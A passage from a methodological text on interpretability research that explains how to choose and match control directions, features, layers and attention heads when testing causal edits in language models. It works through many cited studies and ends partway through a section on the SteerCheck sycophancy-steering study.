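An edit can outperform edits along every random direction and still work through a route the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. It affects experiments that swap the component along a direction between two inputs, as Steele and colleagues did.

A layer with two numbers per token is enough to show how it happens. Suppose the first number is −1 for a blue cup and 1 for a green one, but later layers ignore it. Later layers do respond to the second number, which is always zero on ordinary inputs. The activations are then (−1, 0) for blue and (1, 0) for green. Now take the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2 and replace the blue input's component along v with the green input's:

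(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, so the output changes. The swap used a difference in the first number to activate a normally dormant pathway. Swapping either number alone would have had no effect, because later layers do not use the first number and the second is zero for both inputs.

Comparison with random directions doesn't reveal this problem. In a model with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is unlikely to have large components along both the ignored number and the dormant one, so it will usually fail where the diagonal succeeds. A training procedure that rewards successful swaps, such as distributed alignment search, can find the diagonal because swaps along it succeed. Steele and colleagues observed transfer between contexts, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, since the same dormant pathway could be available in every context.

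A more direct check splits the learned direction into the part that later layers respond to and the part that they do not respond to, then repeats the swap with each. If the model normally uses the direction, the first part should produce most of the effect by itself. In the example, neither part has an effect by itself. The split is harder to make in a real residual stream, where many later components read the same activations and few directions have no influence on any of them.

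Steering can activate a dormant pathway even more easily, because the researcher chooses the vector's length instead of taking it from another input. Adding (0, 1) to the toy layer changes the output, even though the second number never varies on ordinary inputs and so carries no information about the cup. Before treating a successful steering direction as a match for a concept, a researcher should also check that activity along it varies with the concept on unedited text.

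## Comparisons with nearby directions from the same layers

Other features from the same SAE are a stricter control than random directions because they come from the same training run, describe the same activations, and ablating one is the same kind of edit as ablating the matched feature. If ablating the matched feature changes a behaviour and ablating similar features doesn't, the change is probably due to something particular to that feature.

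### Choosing the substitutes

The candidates are all the features in the same dictionary at the same layer. If the claim covers several layers, each layer needs its own set. The researcher then takes four steps:

1. Exclude the matched feature, features that are almost never active, and any others that the claim already treats as part of the match.
2. Measure the properties to be matched, using text that the final test won't use.
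3. Keep the candidates that fall within a fixed tolerance of the matched feature, and draw several before looking at their effects.
4. Edit each one by the same rule as the matched feature, and score it on the same outcome.

| Property to match | Rival explanation it removes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Firing rate (the share of tokens on which a feature is active) | Removing any feature that is active this often has the effect | The control may be active on different tokens |
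| Activation size | Subtracting any learned vector of this length has the effect | As above |
| Activity on the tested tokens | Removing anything active in these contexts has the effect | The control may respond to the same concept |
| Output effect | Any edit that changes the output this much has the effect | Matching on the tested outcome itself would erase the difference |
| Cosine | Any direction in this part of the space has the effect | Close candidates may not exist, or may carry the same concept |
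| Related meaning | The effect belongs to a broader topic | The labels on the features may be wrong |

Each added requirement leaves fewer features that can serve as controls. If one feature in ten meets each of four independent requirements, a dictionary of 16,384 features contains only one or two suitable controls. Most studies therefore match on one or two properties, and some match only on the layer, as Li does with the permuted matches.

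### Features matched on activity

The SAE experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* used controls matched on firing rate and activation size. The researchers trained SAEs on two layers of Pythia-160M and two of Pythia-410M. They labelled each feature with the next token that was most over-represented when the feature was active. They accepted any feature with an enrichment above 4, meaning that this token came next more than four times as often as it did in the text overall.

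This enrichment test rejected all 16 nulls, but they were easy to reject. The nulls in each layer were a random direction, a decoder direction with its coordinates scrambled, a decoder direction with added noise, and a feature that was almost never active. None scored above 1.2. Even the decoder directions with added noise scored only 1.0 to 1.2, while the features they came from scored 137 to 187.

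The researchers then took the 150 most enriched features at each layer and ablated them on separate text. A feature passed if removing it raised the model's prediction loss on the feature's own token, and if that increase exceeded the increase on other tokens by at least 1.96 standard errors. Each feature had three controls from the same layer with similar activity but a different top token. The researchers scored these controls on the tested feature's token and counted a feature's controls as passing only if a majority of them passed. Of the 600 features, 405 had enough data and at least one suitable control.

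As a positive control, the researchers also ablated the gradient of each token's score, which is the direction that raises the score fastest.

| Layer | Enriched features that passed | Matched controls that passed | Gradient directions that passed | Gradient directions with the wrong relative effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
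| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| All four | 0.45 | 0.005 | – | – |

The difference of 0.45 has a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.58, so enrichment picks out features that affect their own token. But the matched controls had little chance of passing. Only 32 features are active on any one token, and a control selected for a different next token will usually be inactive just before the tested token, so subtracting it will usually change nothing.

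The pass rates fit this explanation. Noise alone would push a single control past 1.96 standard errors about 2.5% of the time, and a majority of three independent controls about 0.2% of the time. The observed rates were 2% for the first control in each set and 0.5% for a majority. On this outcome, the controls had little more effect than making no edit. A control that is also active just before the tested token would show whether removing any active feature there has the same effect.

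At layer 8 of Pythia-410M, almost all the gradient directions failed the test, but 42% of the SAE features passed, so the test can detect some effects at that layer. The gradient may be a poor positive control for ablation. It gives the direction in which to push the activations, but the activations may have little or even a negative component along it, and removing that component needn't hurt the prediction. The result was similar to the overall one in the two Pythia-160M layers, where the positive control worked. In those layers, 40% of the enriched features passed and none of the negative controls did.

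A feature that fails the ablation test may still be relevant. When the researchers added each feature where it was normally inactive, 65% of the 405 features helped their token, including 100 of the 222 that had failed under ablation. The addition test had no matched controls, so some of these effects may not be specific.

The 0.45 also leaves out 191 features whose tokens were too rare in the test text. Counting them as failures lowers it to 0.31. For 118 of them, the top token was the "send" in "Townsend", which came from a single article.

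### Other decoder directions at the same tokens

One way to avoid inactive controls is to keep the tested feature's activity and replace only its direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, which studied SAE features that are supposed to stop language models from revealing personal information. They fine-tuned three models on invented medical notes containing names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses. For each type of information at three layers per model, they chose the SAE feature whose suppression most reduced the log-probability of the correct details, then tested it on other patients' details. The edit subtracted twice the feature's contribution wherever the feature was active.

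Seventeen of the 36 cases looked successful by log-probability alone. Only one of them also pushed the correct details far enough down the model's ranking of possible tokens and had at least five times the effect of isotropic random directions on both measures.

For four of the cases involving names, Lee and colleagues then replaced the isotropic directions with the decoder directions of 20 other features from the same SAE. They applied these directions at the same tokens and with the same length as the original edit. The table shows the average change in the log-probability of the correct name.

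| Model and layer | Selected feature | Isotropic directions | Other decoder directions | Decoder directions with a stronger effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | −1.06 | −0.001 | −0.007 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen3 8B, layer 18 | −1.38 | −0.88 | −1.04 | 2 of 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 8 | −4.57 | −1.97 | −6.60 | 14 of 20 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | −2.80 | −7.52 | −9.10 | 20 of 20 |

The new control changed the conclusion for layer 8 of Llama, where the selected feature had more than twice the effect of the isotropic directions but a smaller effect than most of the other decoder directions. In Gemma, the feature already had a smaller effect than the isotropic directions, and the comparison with decoder directions showed that this result wasn't specific to isotropic noise. The rank p-values, in the order of the table, are 0.048, 0.14, 0.71 and 1.

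Lee and colleagues searched for the feature with the largest effect but drew the controls at random, which gave the selected features an advantage. This makes the two failures stronger evidence and the success at layer 16 of Llama slightly weaker evidence, though the advantage can hardly explain the gap between −1.06 and −0.007.

Tests of general ability support the same interpretation. At layer 16 of Llama, the edit changed accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks by at most one percentage point. The edits in Qwen and Gemma lowered accuracy by 12 to 34 points, so they probably impaired name recall by damaging the models in general.

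This control subtracts a direction at tokens where the corresponding feature is often inactive, which pushes the activations towards a negative amount of that feature. This may do more damage than removing a feature that is present. The result for layer 8 of Llama therefore shows that the selected direction isn't unusually effective, but it doesn't show that ablating most other features would suppress names.

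The controls are also close to the tested feature only in that they come from the same dictionary. Lee and colleagues didn't match them on activity or meaning, and 20 random draws from more than 28,000 features will rarely include another feature for names. Llama may still have another feature that works about as well as the successful one.

### Equal changes in the output

When a feature and its control change the output by the same amount, the remaining comparison is where each change occurs. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, studied networks in which this is simple to calculate. The networks learn to solve an equation from physics, taking a position x and a time t as input and returning the solution u. The researchers trained SAEs on the hidden layers, removed individual features, and compared the effects with those of matched control features.

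The last step of these networks is linear. Removing feature k from the last hidden layer therefore changes the solution by

Δu(x, t) = zₖ(x, t) × gₖ

where z is the feature's strength and g is a constant that depends on its direction. To give a control feature j the same average effect, a researcher can multiply its removal by

s = (|gₖ| × average zₖ) / (|gⱼ| × average zⱼ)

If the tested feature changes the solution by 0.03 on average and the control changes it by 0.01, the ratio s is 3. Suppose the claim is that the feature represents a shock, a steep front in the solution. If 80% of the feature's change then falls within the shock and only 20% of the control's does, the size of the edits can't explain the difference.

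A factor of 3 subtracts more of the control than was present, a drawback shared by Lee and colleagues' experiment. Controls that need a factor near 1 are better.

At the last layer, this comparison also adds no information beyond the activations themselves. Patil and colleagues point out that the map of changes there is the feature's activation map times a constant. Removing a feature at an earlier layer is a more informative test, because the remaining layers can move, spread or cancel the change.

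In a language model, the equivalent is to match the KL divergence, as Luo and colleagues did. Matching on the concept's own score would guarantee that the tested feature and the control score the same.

### Differences between real activations

Control directions can reflect a layer's activity without coming from an SAE. Shih and colleagues, for example, built covariance-matched controls from differences between real activations, with the authority component removed. They wanted to test whether the authority direction affects how often a model accepts a false claim. They paired prompts that made the same claim with high or low authority, then swapped the two prompts' activation components along that direction at eight layers.

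The effects of swapping both ways added up to 68% of the behavioural gap between the prompts in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo. Two perfect swaps would total 200%, so the average swap in Qwen reproduced about a third of the gap. Swaps along isotropic random directions had almost no effect.

The paper reports that the authority directions had 18 times the effect of the best covariance-matched control in Qwen, 2.9 times in Llama and 2.2 times in OLMo. The Qwen figure is doubtful, because the paper's appendix gives an average effect per swap of 0.35 for the authority directions and 0.049 for the strongest control, a ratio of about 7. The average control had an effect of 0.017, which would make the ratio about 21, so the reported 18 looks more like a comparison with a typical control.

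The smaller margins also mean that some controls had a real effect. The strongest control closed about 19% of the gap in Llama and 14% in OLMo, on the same scale as the 56% and 30%. A comparison with only isotropic directions would not have shown this.

The controls matter even more when Shih and colleagues reuse directions from one task in another. Authority directions from questions about colours closed 8.5% of the gap on questions about materials, compared with 57.4% for directions fitted to the materials task. The strongest of eight matched controls closed 4.3%, and the 95% interval for the difference between 8.5% and 4.3% runs from 0 to 10.3 percentage points. The 8.5% is therefore weaker evidence of a match between the two tasks than it would be against a baseline of zero.

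The reverse test gave a clearer result. Directions from the materials task closed 21.4% of the gap on colours, 19.9 percentage points more than the strongest control but less than the 73.6% closed by directions fitted to colours.

### Too few close candidates

Matching on cosine is the most direct way to make a control geometrically close, but an SAE may not contain enough candidates. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* tested features that respond to one word and its variants, and measured how much ablating each one lowered the model's score for that word. Ablating the first controls, which were matched on activation size, had almost no effect. The word's rank stayed within a factor of two of its original rank in at least 99.96% of these ablations. As in the Pythia experiment, many of these controls were probably inactive at the positions that mattered.

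*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* selected features whose decoder directions pointed towards the word's embedding, the vector that represents the word at the model's input. Removing any direction with that alignment might lower the word's score, so a closer control was needed. To test this, the researchers looked for other features whose cosine similarity with the embedding was within 0.02 of the tested feature's.

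In Gemma-2-2B, the typical feature had at most two such candidates among 16,384, and in Llama 3.1 8B it had none. When there were fewer than five, the researchers used the five nearest features instead, but these weren't close. The median gap in cosine was 0.18 in Gemma and 0.51 in Llama. At layer 1 of Llama, the typical tested feature had a cosine of 0.65 with its word, so a control 0.51 lower would have only 0.14.

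| Model and layer | Change in the word's score, tested features | Change in the word's score, nearest controls |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 1 | −0.009 | −0.003 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | −0.012 | +0.005 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | −0.140 | +0.007 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | −0.475 | −0.035 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 1 | −1.908 | −1.318 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 8 | −0.510 | −0.221 |
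| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | −0.974 | −0.337 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 24 | −0.404 | −0.217 |

The tested features had a significantly larger effect than the controls everywhere except layer 6 of Gemma. But in Llama the controls reproduced between 35% and 69% of the effect, despite the wide gaps between them and the tested features. Closer controls, if they existed, might have reproduced more.

In Gemma, 315 controls across five layers fell within 0.02 of their targets. Their median effect was practically zero (+0.00004, compared with −0.0032 for the tested features), so alignment alone doesn't seem to produce the effect in Gemma. Llama, where the controls mattered most, had no controls that close, so the same check isn't possible there.

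### Related meanings

A control direction can also be close in meaning to the direction being tested. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) built a fear direction for a model that processes images and text, using emotional photographs that showed no structural damage, and added it while the model assessed buildings after earthquakes. The model then flagged 28 of 37 unsafe buildings (75.7%), up from 10 (27.0%). Neither a matched happiness direction (p = 0.84) nor a random direction (p = 0.46) had a significant effect.

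The happiness control makes it less likely that any emotional direction would have worked. It doesn't rule out that any unpleasant emotion would have worked, and anger or disgust would be a closer control for that. With only 37 unsafe buildings, a non-significant result is compatible with a moderate effect, so a direct test of fear against happiness would be more informative than two separate p-values.

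The fear direction also made the model label more buildings "unsafe" when they weren't in that category. Zhou's measures of sensitivity and caution imply about 10 false alarms among these 28 buildings, up from none. The model became more likely to answer "unsafe" but no better at recognising damage. A direction for alarm, or for the answer "unsafe" itself, might have the same effect, so either would be a demanding control for the claim that the original direction represents fear.

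### When a control carries the same concept

The closer a control is to the matched feature, the more likely it is to carry part of the same concept. SAEs often divide one concept among several features (feature splitting). One feature might respond to Paris in travel writing and another to Paris in political news. If the second is used as a control for the first, ablating it may also damage the model's knowledge of Paris and make a genuine match appear nonspecific.

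Such relatives can be common. In the Pythia experiment, at least 118 of the 600 selected features, spread over four SAEs, shared the same top token. The researchers therefore required controls to have a different top token, and the single-token study likewise excluded every other single-token feature it had detected. These rules prevent related features from counting against a genuine match, but they also exclude the strongest competitors.

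Reporting how similar each control is to the match helps readers judge how much of the control's effect could come from overlap between the two. Suppose ablating the match lowers a score by 10 points and ablating the control lowers it by 6. If effects are roughly linear and the two edits have the same length, overlap with the match contributes c times the match's effect, where c is the cosine between the two directions. At a cosine of 0.3, overlap accounts for 3 of the 6 points, and the other 3 need another explanation. The report should also include how often the two features are active on the same tokens (co-activation).

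A search for high cosines or frequent co-activation can miss related features. The strengths of SAE features can't be negative, so, as Patil and colleagues note, an SAE may need two features for a quantity that takes both signs, one active where the quantity is positive and the other where it is negative. The two are never active together, and their directions may be nearly opposite.

Plotting each control's effect against its similarity to the match helps show why nearby controls have an effect. If any edit in that layer does some damage, distant controls will have about the same effect as close ones. If the close controls carry part of the concept, the effect will shrink as similarity falls. In Gemma, *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* found almost no correlation between a control's cosine with the word and its effect (−0.024 over 2,950 control ablations),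 so there was little sign of a shared concept. The plot needs some distant controls, because a trend can't appear if all the controls are equally close.

Splitting also probably doesn't explain the failure at layer 8 of Llama in Lee and colleagues' study, because 20 features drawn at random from 32,768 would be very unlikely to include 14 that represent names.

When several features seem to share a concept, researchers can ablate them together and compare the result with ablating an equally large group of unrelated features with similar activity. This can reveal an effect that single ablations miss. When researchers ablated individual single-token features in Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding word stayed within twice its original rank for 98% of features, compared with 71% in Gemma-2-2B with one published set of SAEs. Their explanation is that other features in the Llama SAEs compensate for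 the missing one, which ablating the whole group would test.

Shih and colleagues' attempt to extend their authority direction shows why the group of comparison directions matters. Adding a second direction in Qwen raised the average effect of a swap from 33% to 69% of the gap, but many random mixtures of the three directions they had added did better than that second direction. This could be contamination, since all the mixtures came from directions fitted to the authority data. Using all four directions together avoids the problem, because mixing the added directions no longer changes the subspace. The four directions reproduced 84% of the gap but failed the shuffled-label comparison, so splitting alone doesn't show that the added directions are specific to authority.

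If a group of features passes the comparison with nearby directions, the result supports a claim about the group, such as that five features in one model correspond to three in another, but it doesn't show which individual features correspond. The researcher also has to fix the rule for group membership before seeing any effects. Otherwise, any control direction that produces the same effect could be added to the group instead of counting as evidence against the match.

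## Positive results at single sites in a span of layers

Researchers often test a match at every layer of a model and report the layer where it worked best. A match that beats its controls at one layer out of 32 is much weaker evidence than one that beats them at a layer the researcher chose beforehand, because testing 32 layers gives 32 chances for a false positive.

### How many false positives to expect

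Suppose no layer has a real effect and each test has a 5% false-positive rate. With 32 independent tests, the probability of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81

and the average number is 1.6. Neighbouring layers aren't independent, because they share the residual stream and usually the same prompts. A quirk of the prompts that causes a false positive at layer 12 will often cause others at layers 11 and 13. This makes 0.81 only a guide. If the 32 layers behaved like eight independent tests, the probability would be 0.34. The average would still be 1.6, so the false positives would come in clumps.

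A run of positive layers is therefore less convincing than it looks. Suppose each layer has a 1-in-20 chance of a false positive. If layers were independent, three particular neighbours would all be false positives about once in 8,000 sweeps. If they were perfectly correlated, it would happen once in 20. A real sweep lies between these extremes, and *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) suggests finding out where with cluster-based permutation tests from brain imaging. A researcher can shuffle the labels many times, keep the layers in order, and record the longest run of positives each time. The longest run in the real data should be longer than nearly all of these.

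Positive results at two adjacent layers on the same prompts are closer to one observation measured twice than to a replication. A positive result on new prompts, with another training seed or in a different model would be better evidence.

### Giving the controls the same search

One remedy is to compare the match at its best layer with each control at its own best layer. Suppose the match gets its highest score, 2.9, at layer 12, and only 1 of 99 control directions scores as high there. The rank p-value at that layer is 2/100 = 0.02. But if 14 of the controls reach 2.9 at some layer, the p-value for the whole sweep is 15/100 = 0.15.

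The search is larger for matches between two models, since two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs of layers. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shows that the highest similarity over all pairs is inflated even for unrelated models, and that the inflation grows with the number of pairs. It corrects for this by repeatedly shuffling the examples in one model and taking the highest similarity each time, which gives a set of null scores. The same shuffle has to apply to every layer, because separate shuffles would remove the correlation between layers and make the null scores too high.

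Scores also need a common scale, or the noisiest layer may score highest. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) looked for the layers where a language model uses demographic identity, by editing each of 32 layers in turn on 240 items per identity type. It divided each layer's average effect by its standard error, then corrected for picking the best of 32. Three times, the layer with the largest average effect failed this test while a layer with a smaller, steadier effect passed. In one sweep, effects of 0.0030 at layer 7 and 0.0026 at layer 10 failed, but an effect of 0.0010 at layer 1 passed.

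A common shortcut is to choose the best of several candidates and test only that one against shuffled labels, which can greatly increase the false positive rate. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026), a paper on prediction from repeated measurements of the same people, reports what happened when the best of eight candidate models was chosen on data with no real signal. The shortcut gave a false positive 24% of the time. Repeating the choice for every shuffle reduced the rate to 4%.

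### Choosing the site on separate data

Another remedy is to choose the layer on half of the prompts and test it on the other half. The second half then involves only one test, so the result needs no correction for the other 31 layers. But each half has less data, and noise in the first half may lead the researcher to choose the wrong layer. The halves also have to be properly separate, since if both contained paraphrases of the same prompt, its quirks would affect both the choice of layer and the test.

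*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured how choosing the layer on test data affects results for models trained on brain recordings. Across 36 combinations of benchmark, model and starting weights, choosing the layer on validation data instead lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average, and by 0.191 in one case. In nine combinations, an intermediate layer had seemed to beat the model's output only because the layer was chosen on test data.

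An intermediate layer kept its advantage in 11 combinations, and the largest advantage was 0.202. But an untrained copy of that model had a similar curve across layers, so the advantage came from the architecture rather than training. Splitting the data removes luck from the choice of layer, but the result still needs a control such as an untrained model.

Splitting also leaves the controls at a layer that suited the tested direction, as in *How Far Can You Steer?*. To support the claim that a direction works better than random directions at any layer, researchers need to choose a layer separately for each control, using the first half.

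### Matching depth and the number of edited layers

Controls for a site must match more than the size of the edit. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) studied where to ablate a concept direction, using 17 concepts, such as sarcasm and urgency, in 29 models. The direction that separates sentences with and without a concept changes from layer to layer. Henry divided each model's layers into segments around the peaks in this separation, averaging 2.21 segments per concept. Henry proposed that the direction settles by the end of a segment, which would make the next layer, called the handoff layer, a particularly good place to ablate it.

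In 341 of 493 model-concept pairs (69%), ablating at the handoff layer removed more of the final separation than ablating at the peak. But a handoff layer is never earlier than its peak, and a later edit leaves fewer layers that can rebuild the concept. Henry therefore compared the handoff layers with other layers at a similar depth.

| Control | Pairs | Handoff layers did better | Average advantage (percentage points) |
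|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, matched to the first handoff layer | 382 | 94.5% | +41.9 |
| One layer for each handoff layer | 493 | 53.3% | −5.7 |
| The same, only pairs with every control layer after its segment | 40 | 40.0% | −2.8 |

The first comparison was unfair because it ablated an average of 2.57 handoff layers but only one control layer, and the handoff layers were much deeper, at 64% of the model's depth on average compared with 36%. With equal numbers of layers ablated at similar depths, the win rate was indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.456 across models). The negative average mostly reflects two GPT-2 models in which ablation often increased the separation. Without those two models, the average is +1.9 points.

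The corrected comparison also has a weakness, because the last segment always runs to the model's final layer and leaves no later layer to use as a control. In 453 of the 493 pairs, Henry had to take at least one control from inside a segment, normally the layer just before the handoff layer. Two neighbouring layers would probably give similar results whether or not settling matters. The 40 cleaner pairs can't resolve this because 17 come from one model with faulty stored data. The result justifies withdrawing the original claim, as Henry did, but it is only moderate evidence that settling makes no difference.

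A random-direction control would not have revealed the problem. At the handoff layers, ablating the concept direction removed 66.3% of the separation on average, while ablating random directions removed 0.07%. The concept direction removed more than any of the ten random directions in each of the 472 pairs tested. This is good evidence about the direction, but it doesn't show whether the layer is special.

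### Random sets of attention heads

The same issue arises when a site is a set of attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) studied heads that attend to the relevant part of an image in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text. They ranked the heads in 12 ways and took the top 100 each time. The rankings differed in the question, the source of the images and the tokens whose attention they measured.

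They then ran two tests on each set. In the necessity test, they stopped the heads from attending to the image and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell, compared with the fall for an unrelated image. In the steering test, they used a grid of four pictures, forced the heads to attend to either the correct picture or a wrong one, and compared the probability of the right answer in the two cases.

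| Random sets of 100 heads | How they were matched | Discovered sets that beat all 20 on necessity | Discovered sets that beat all 20 on steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-layer | Number of heads only | Not tested | Not ranked |
| Layer-matched | Same number of heads in each layer | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Attention-matched | Same layers and similar attention to images | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

Twenty draws are too few to correct for testing 12 sets, so Kadir and Sonntag compared each of the two strongest sets with 250 layer-matched sets. Both scored higher than all 250 of their controls, which gives a corrected p-value of 12/251 = 0.048. The gap is more persuasive than the p-value, because the two scores, 0.116 and 0.126, were more than 17 standard deviations above the average control. The necessity result also held in two other models.

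In steering, by contrast, the set with the highest necessity score scored 0.148, close to the averages of 0.147 for layer-matched sets and 0.132 for any-layer sets. Individual layer-matched sets ranged from −0.34 to +0.84, so comparison with a single random set could have made this set look much better or much worse than chance. Two earlier studies of visual heads each used only one random set.

Four sets beat the attention-matched controls on steering, but this is weak evidence because the sets share many heads and none beat the layer-matched controls. The result also shows that matching an extra property doesn't always make a control harder to beat. The failure on steering may depend on the strength of the edit, since a pilot at lower strength suggested that several discovered sets did better than random ones.

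Layer matching can also change a conclusion about where heads are. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) re-examined a method that had located heads associated with social bias mainly in late layers. With a layer-matched reference, the heads' average layer was 11.7 in a Qwen model (an even spread would give 13.5) and 13.7 in a Llama model (an even spread would give 15.5). The late concentration did not appear in any of the eight versions of the analysis.

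### A leading feature that changes with the prompts

A search over features has the same problem as a search over layers. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for SAE features associated with mistakes by GPT-2 small. They compared the activity of 24,576 features at layer 8 on correct and incorrect answers across 300 prompts. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other.

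The leading feature, number 17,491, had an automatic label about cryptographic keys. It was active almost only when the object in the sentence was "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of those 45 prompts, compared with 7.5% of the others. Ablating the feature changed the number of correct answers on the 45 prompts from three to two, which didn't support the idea that the feature caused the mistakes by confusing two meanings of "keys".

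Moghadasi and Ghaderi then repeated the analysis with prompts generated from five random seeds, including the original one. The model failed on 75% to 93% of the "keys" prompts in every run, so the behaviour is real. But feature 17,491 ranked first in only one of the five runs.

This instability is less damaging than it sounds, because the three features that ranked first in the other runs were second, third and fifth in the original one, and the standardised differences for the top five ranged only from 2.78 to 2.93. Several features probably respond to "keys" about equally well, so small changes in the prompts decide which comes first. The number of significant features also fell from 146 to 5 without the "keys" prompts, which is consistent with this explanation, although fewer mistakes remained to analyse. A claim about the group would therefore be more stable than a claim about the top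 feature, and the natural test would be to ablate the whole group.

### Evidence that supports a single site

Some mechanisms are localised, so a positive result at one site can be genuine. For example, in *Fixed-Interface State Transfer Reveals Reuse in Controlled Routing*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a GPT-2 model that chooses between adding, subtracting and copying according to a control token in the prompt. They took the internal state that produced the right choice and inserted it into runs that lacked it. They selected the layer and position on one set of prompts, then tested that layer and position once on other prompts.

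At layer 0, on the control token, the inserted state gave an accuracy of 0.799, compared with 0.824 for the original learned token and 0.333 for guessing. Accuracy fell steadily across later layers and reached chance by layer 23, which is more convincing than high accuracy at a single layer would be.

Lu and colleagues also ablated 12 heads they had selected for this behaviour, and accuracy fell by 4.0 percentage points. Across 60 random sets of heads from the same layers, ablation lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on average and at most 1.5. The selected heads therefore matter more than typical heads in those layers, though the small drop suggests that other heads also contribute much of the behaviour.

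The replication in Qwen models was partial. Inserting the state at the token for the operation gave perfect accuracy, while inserting it at a different position gave 0.383. But in one rerun, random substitutes for part of the inserted state reached 0.863, so there is better evidence that the position matters than that the exact content does. Lu and colleagues warn that although their procedure prevents later adjustment to the test prompts, it doesn't show that the chosen site is the only one that would work.

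A result that holds across models and prompts can still mislead if the control for location is too easy to pass. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans a rhyme before writing a line. Replacing the features for the planned word affected the line's ending only when done at the newline before the line. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested this on four small open models using cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs whose features write to several later layers. For each of seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, Jacopin edited one token at a time in a prompt that ended just before the rhyming word.

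Only one position worked in each of the seven combinations. It was the final token in six and the token before it in the seventh. In a wider set of 444 pairs of prompt and injected feature, the effect was detectable in 247, and it peaked at the final token in all of them. If every position were equally likely to work, the chance of the effect peaking within the last two tokens in all seven combinations would be about 3 in 100 million.

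However, that calculation uses the wrong null. When Jacopin injected random features, 25 of 30 also had their largest effect on their own preferred words at the final token, the position closest to the output. Where the effect peaks therefore depends mostly on the network, and only the size of the effect is specific to the rhyme features. In two combinations, the real feature raised its word's probability to 0.48 and 0.85, while no random feature raised its own preferred word above 0.003. The other five combinations had little or no effect on the text the models would write.

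The newline, the site in the original claim, had no effect on the rhyme. In a stricter test on one model, Jacopin replaced the newline's entire state at every layer with the state from a poem with a different rhyme. The line took on the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 cases without the replacement (p = 0.12). Jacopin had registered the criteria for this test in advance. One criterion for the random features, a limit on relative changes, proved unsuitable for words with tiny starting probabilities, so Jacopin replaced it with an absolute limit.

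### Replication at the same depth in another model

Layer numbers don't correspond across models of different depths, so replication requires giving a layer's position relative to the model's depth. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) asked models for the symbol assigned to the language of a passage, then replaced activations near the end of the prompt with those from a passage in another language. If the edit transferred the language, the model should answer with the symbol that its own prompt assigns to the new language.

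In Qwen3.6-27B, this worked at layers between 56% and 66% of the model's depth without destroying its ability to do the task. In gemma-4-31B, it worked at only one layer that Mazaheri considered interpretable, at 60% depth. The agreement with Qwen3.6-27B gives this isolated positive some support, though a false positive at a random depth would fall in the same range about one time in ten. Three different pairings of passages gave effects of 0.107 to 0.170 at the gemma-4-31B layer, so the result is less likely to be a fluke of one set of pairs.

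The choice of pairs made a large difference on a second task, where Mazaheri tested 42 components (layers, blocks and heads) with a correction for multiple tests. Four pairings gave 21, 19, 15 and 23 significant components, but only 14 were significant in all four. The correction doesn't account for this variation because it treats the pairing as fixed. Most of the unstable components were individual heads with small effects, so a claim about one head needs to be tested with several pairings.

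### When every single site fails

A sweep can also miss a mechanism that spans several sites. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, gave a Llama model five examples of a task, such as writing a word in capitals, followed by a new input. They replaced the activation at one token with an average from a different task, trying each of the 28 layers. The model never switched tasks, even though a simple classifier could identify the task from the last example's activations with 100% accuracy.

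Replacing the activations of all the example tokens at layer 8 made the model switch tasks in 96% of 50 trials for one pair of tasks. Random activations in the same positions had no effect. Most pairs transferred poorly, and the average over 56 pairs was 16.7% when Cheng and Zhang replaced only the activations of the example answers' tokens. The successful pairs still show that the failures when replacing one position at a time didn't mean the information was absent or unused.

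The evidence for layer 8 is weaker. In the main model, Cheng and Zhang tried these larger replacements only at layers 8, 12, 14 and 16. Layer 8 was both the best and the earliest layer they tested, so the effective range may start at an earlier layer. When a researcher edits several positions or layers together, the controls have to edit just as many, as in Henry's corrected comparison.

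## Reporting a match that passes some controls and fails others

Many of the matches in the studies above beat some of their controls and not others. The claim a researcher can make depends on which control the match failed, how narrowly, and whether the test could have detected a genuine match. *SteerCheck*, published by Luo and colleagues in August 2026, is an unusually complete example. It compared one steering direction with three families of controls under rules fixed in advance, and the results were mixed.

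### One direction and three families of controls

The tested direction, for resisting sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, had an average effect of 4.23 over 128 test questions. Luo and colleagues built it by contrastive activation addition at layer 28, from pairs in which one answer resists the user's view and the other goes along with it.

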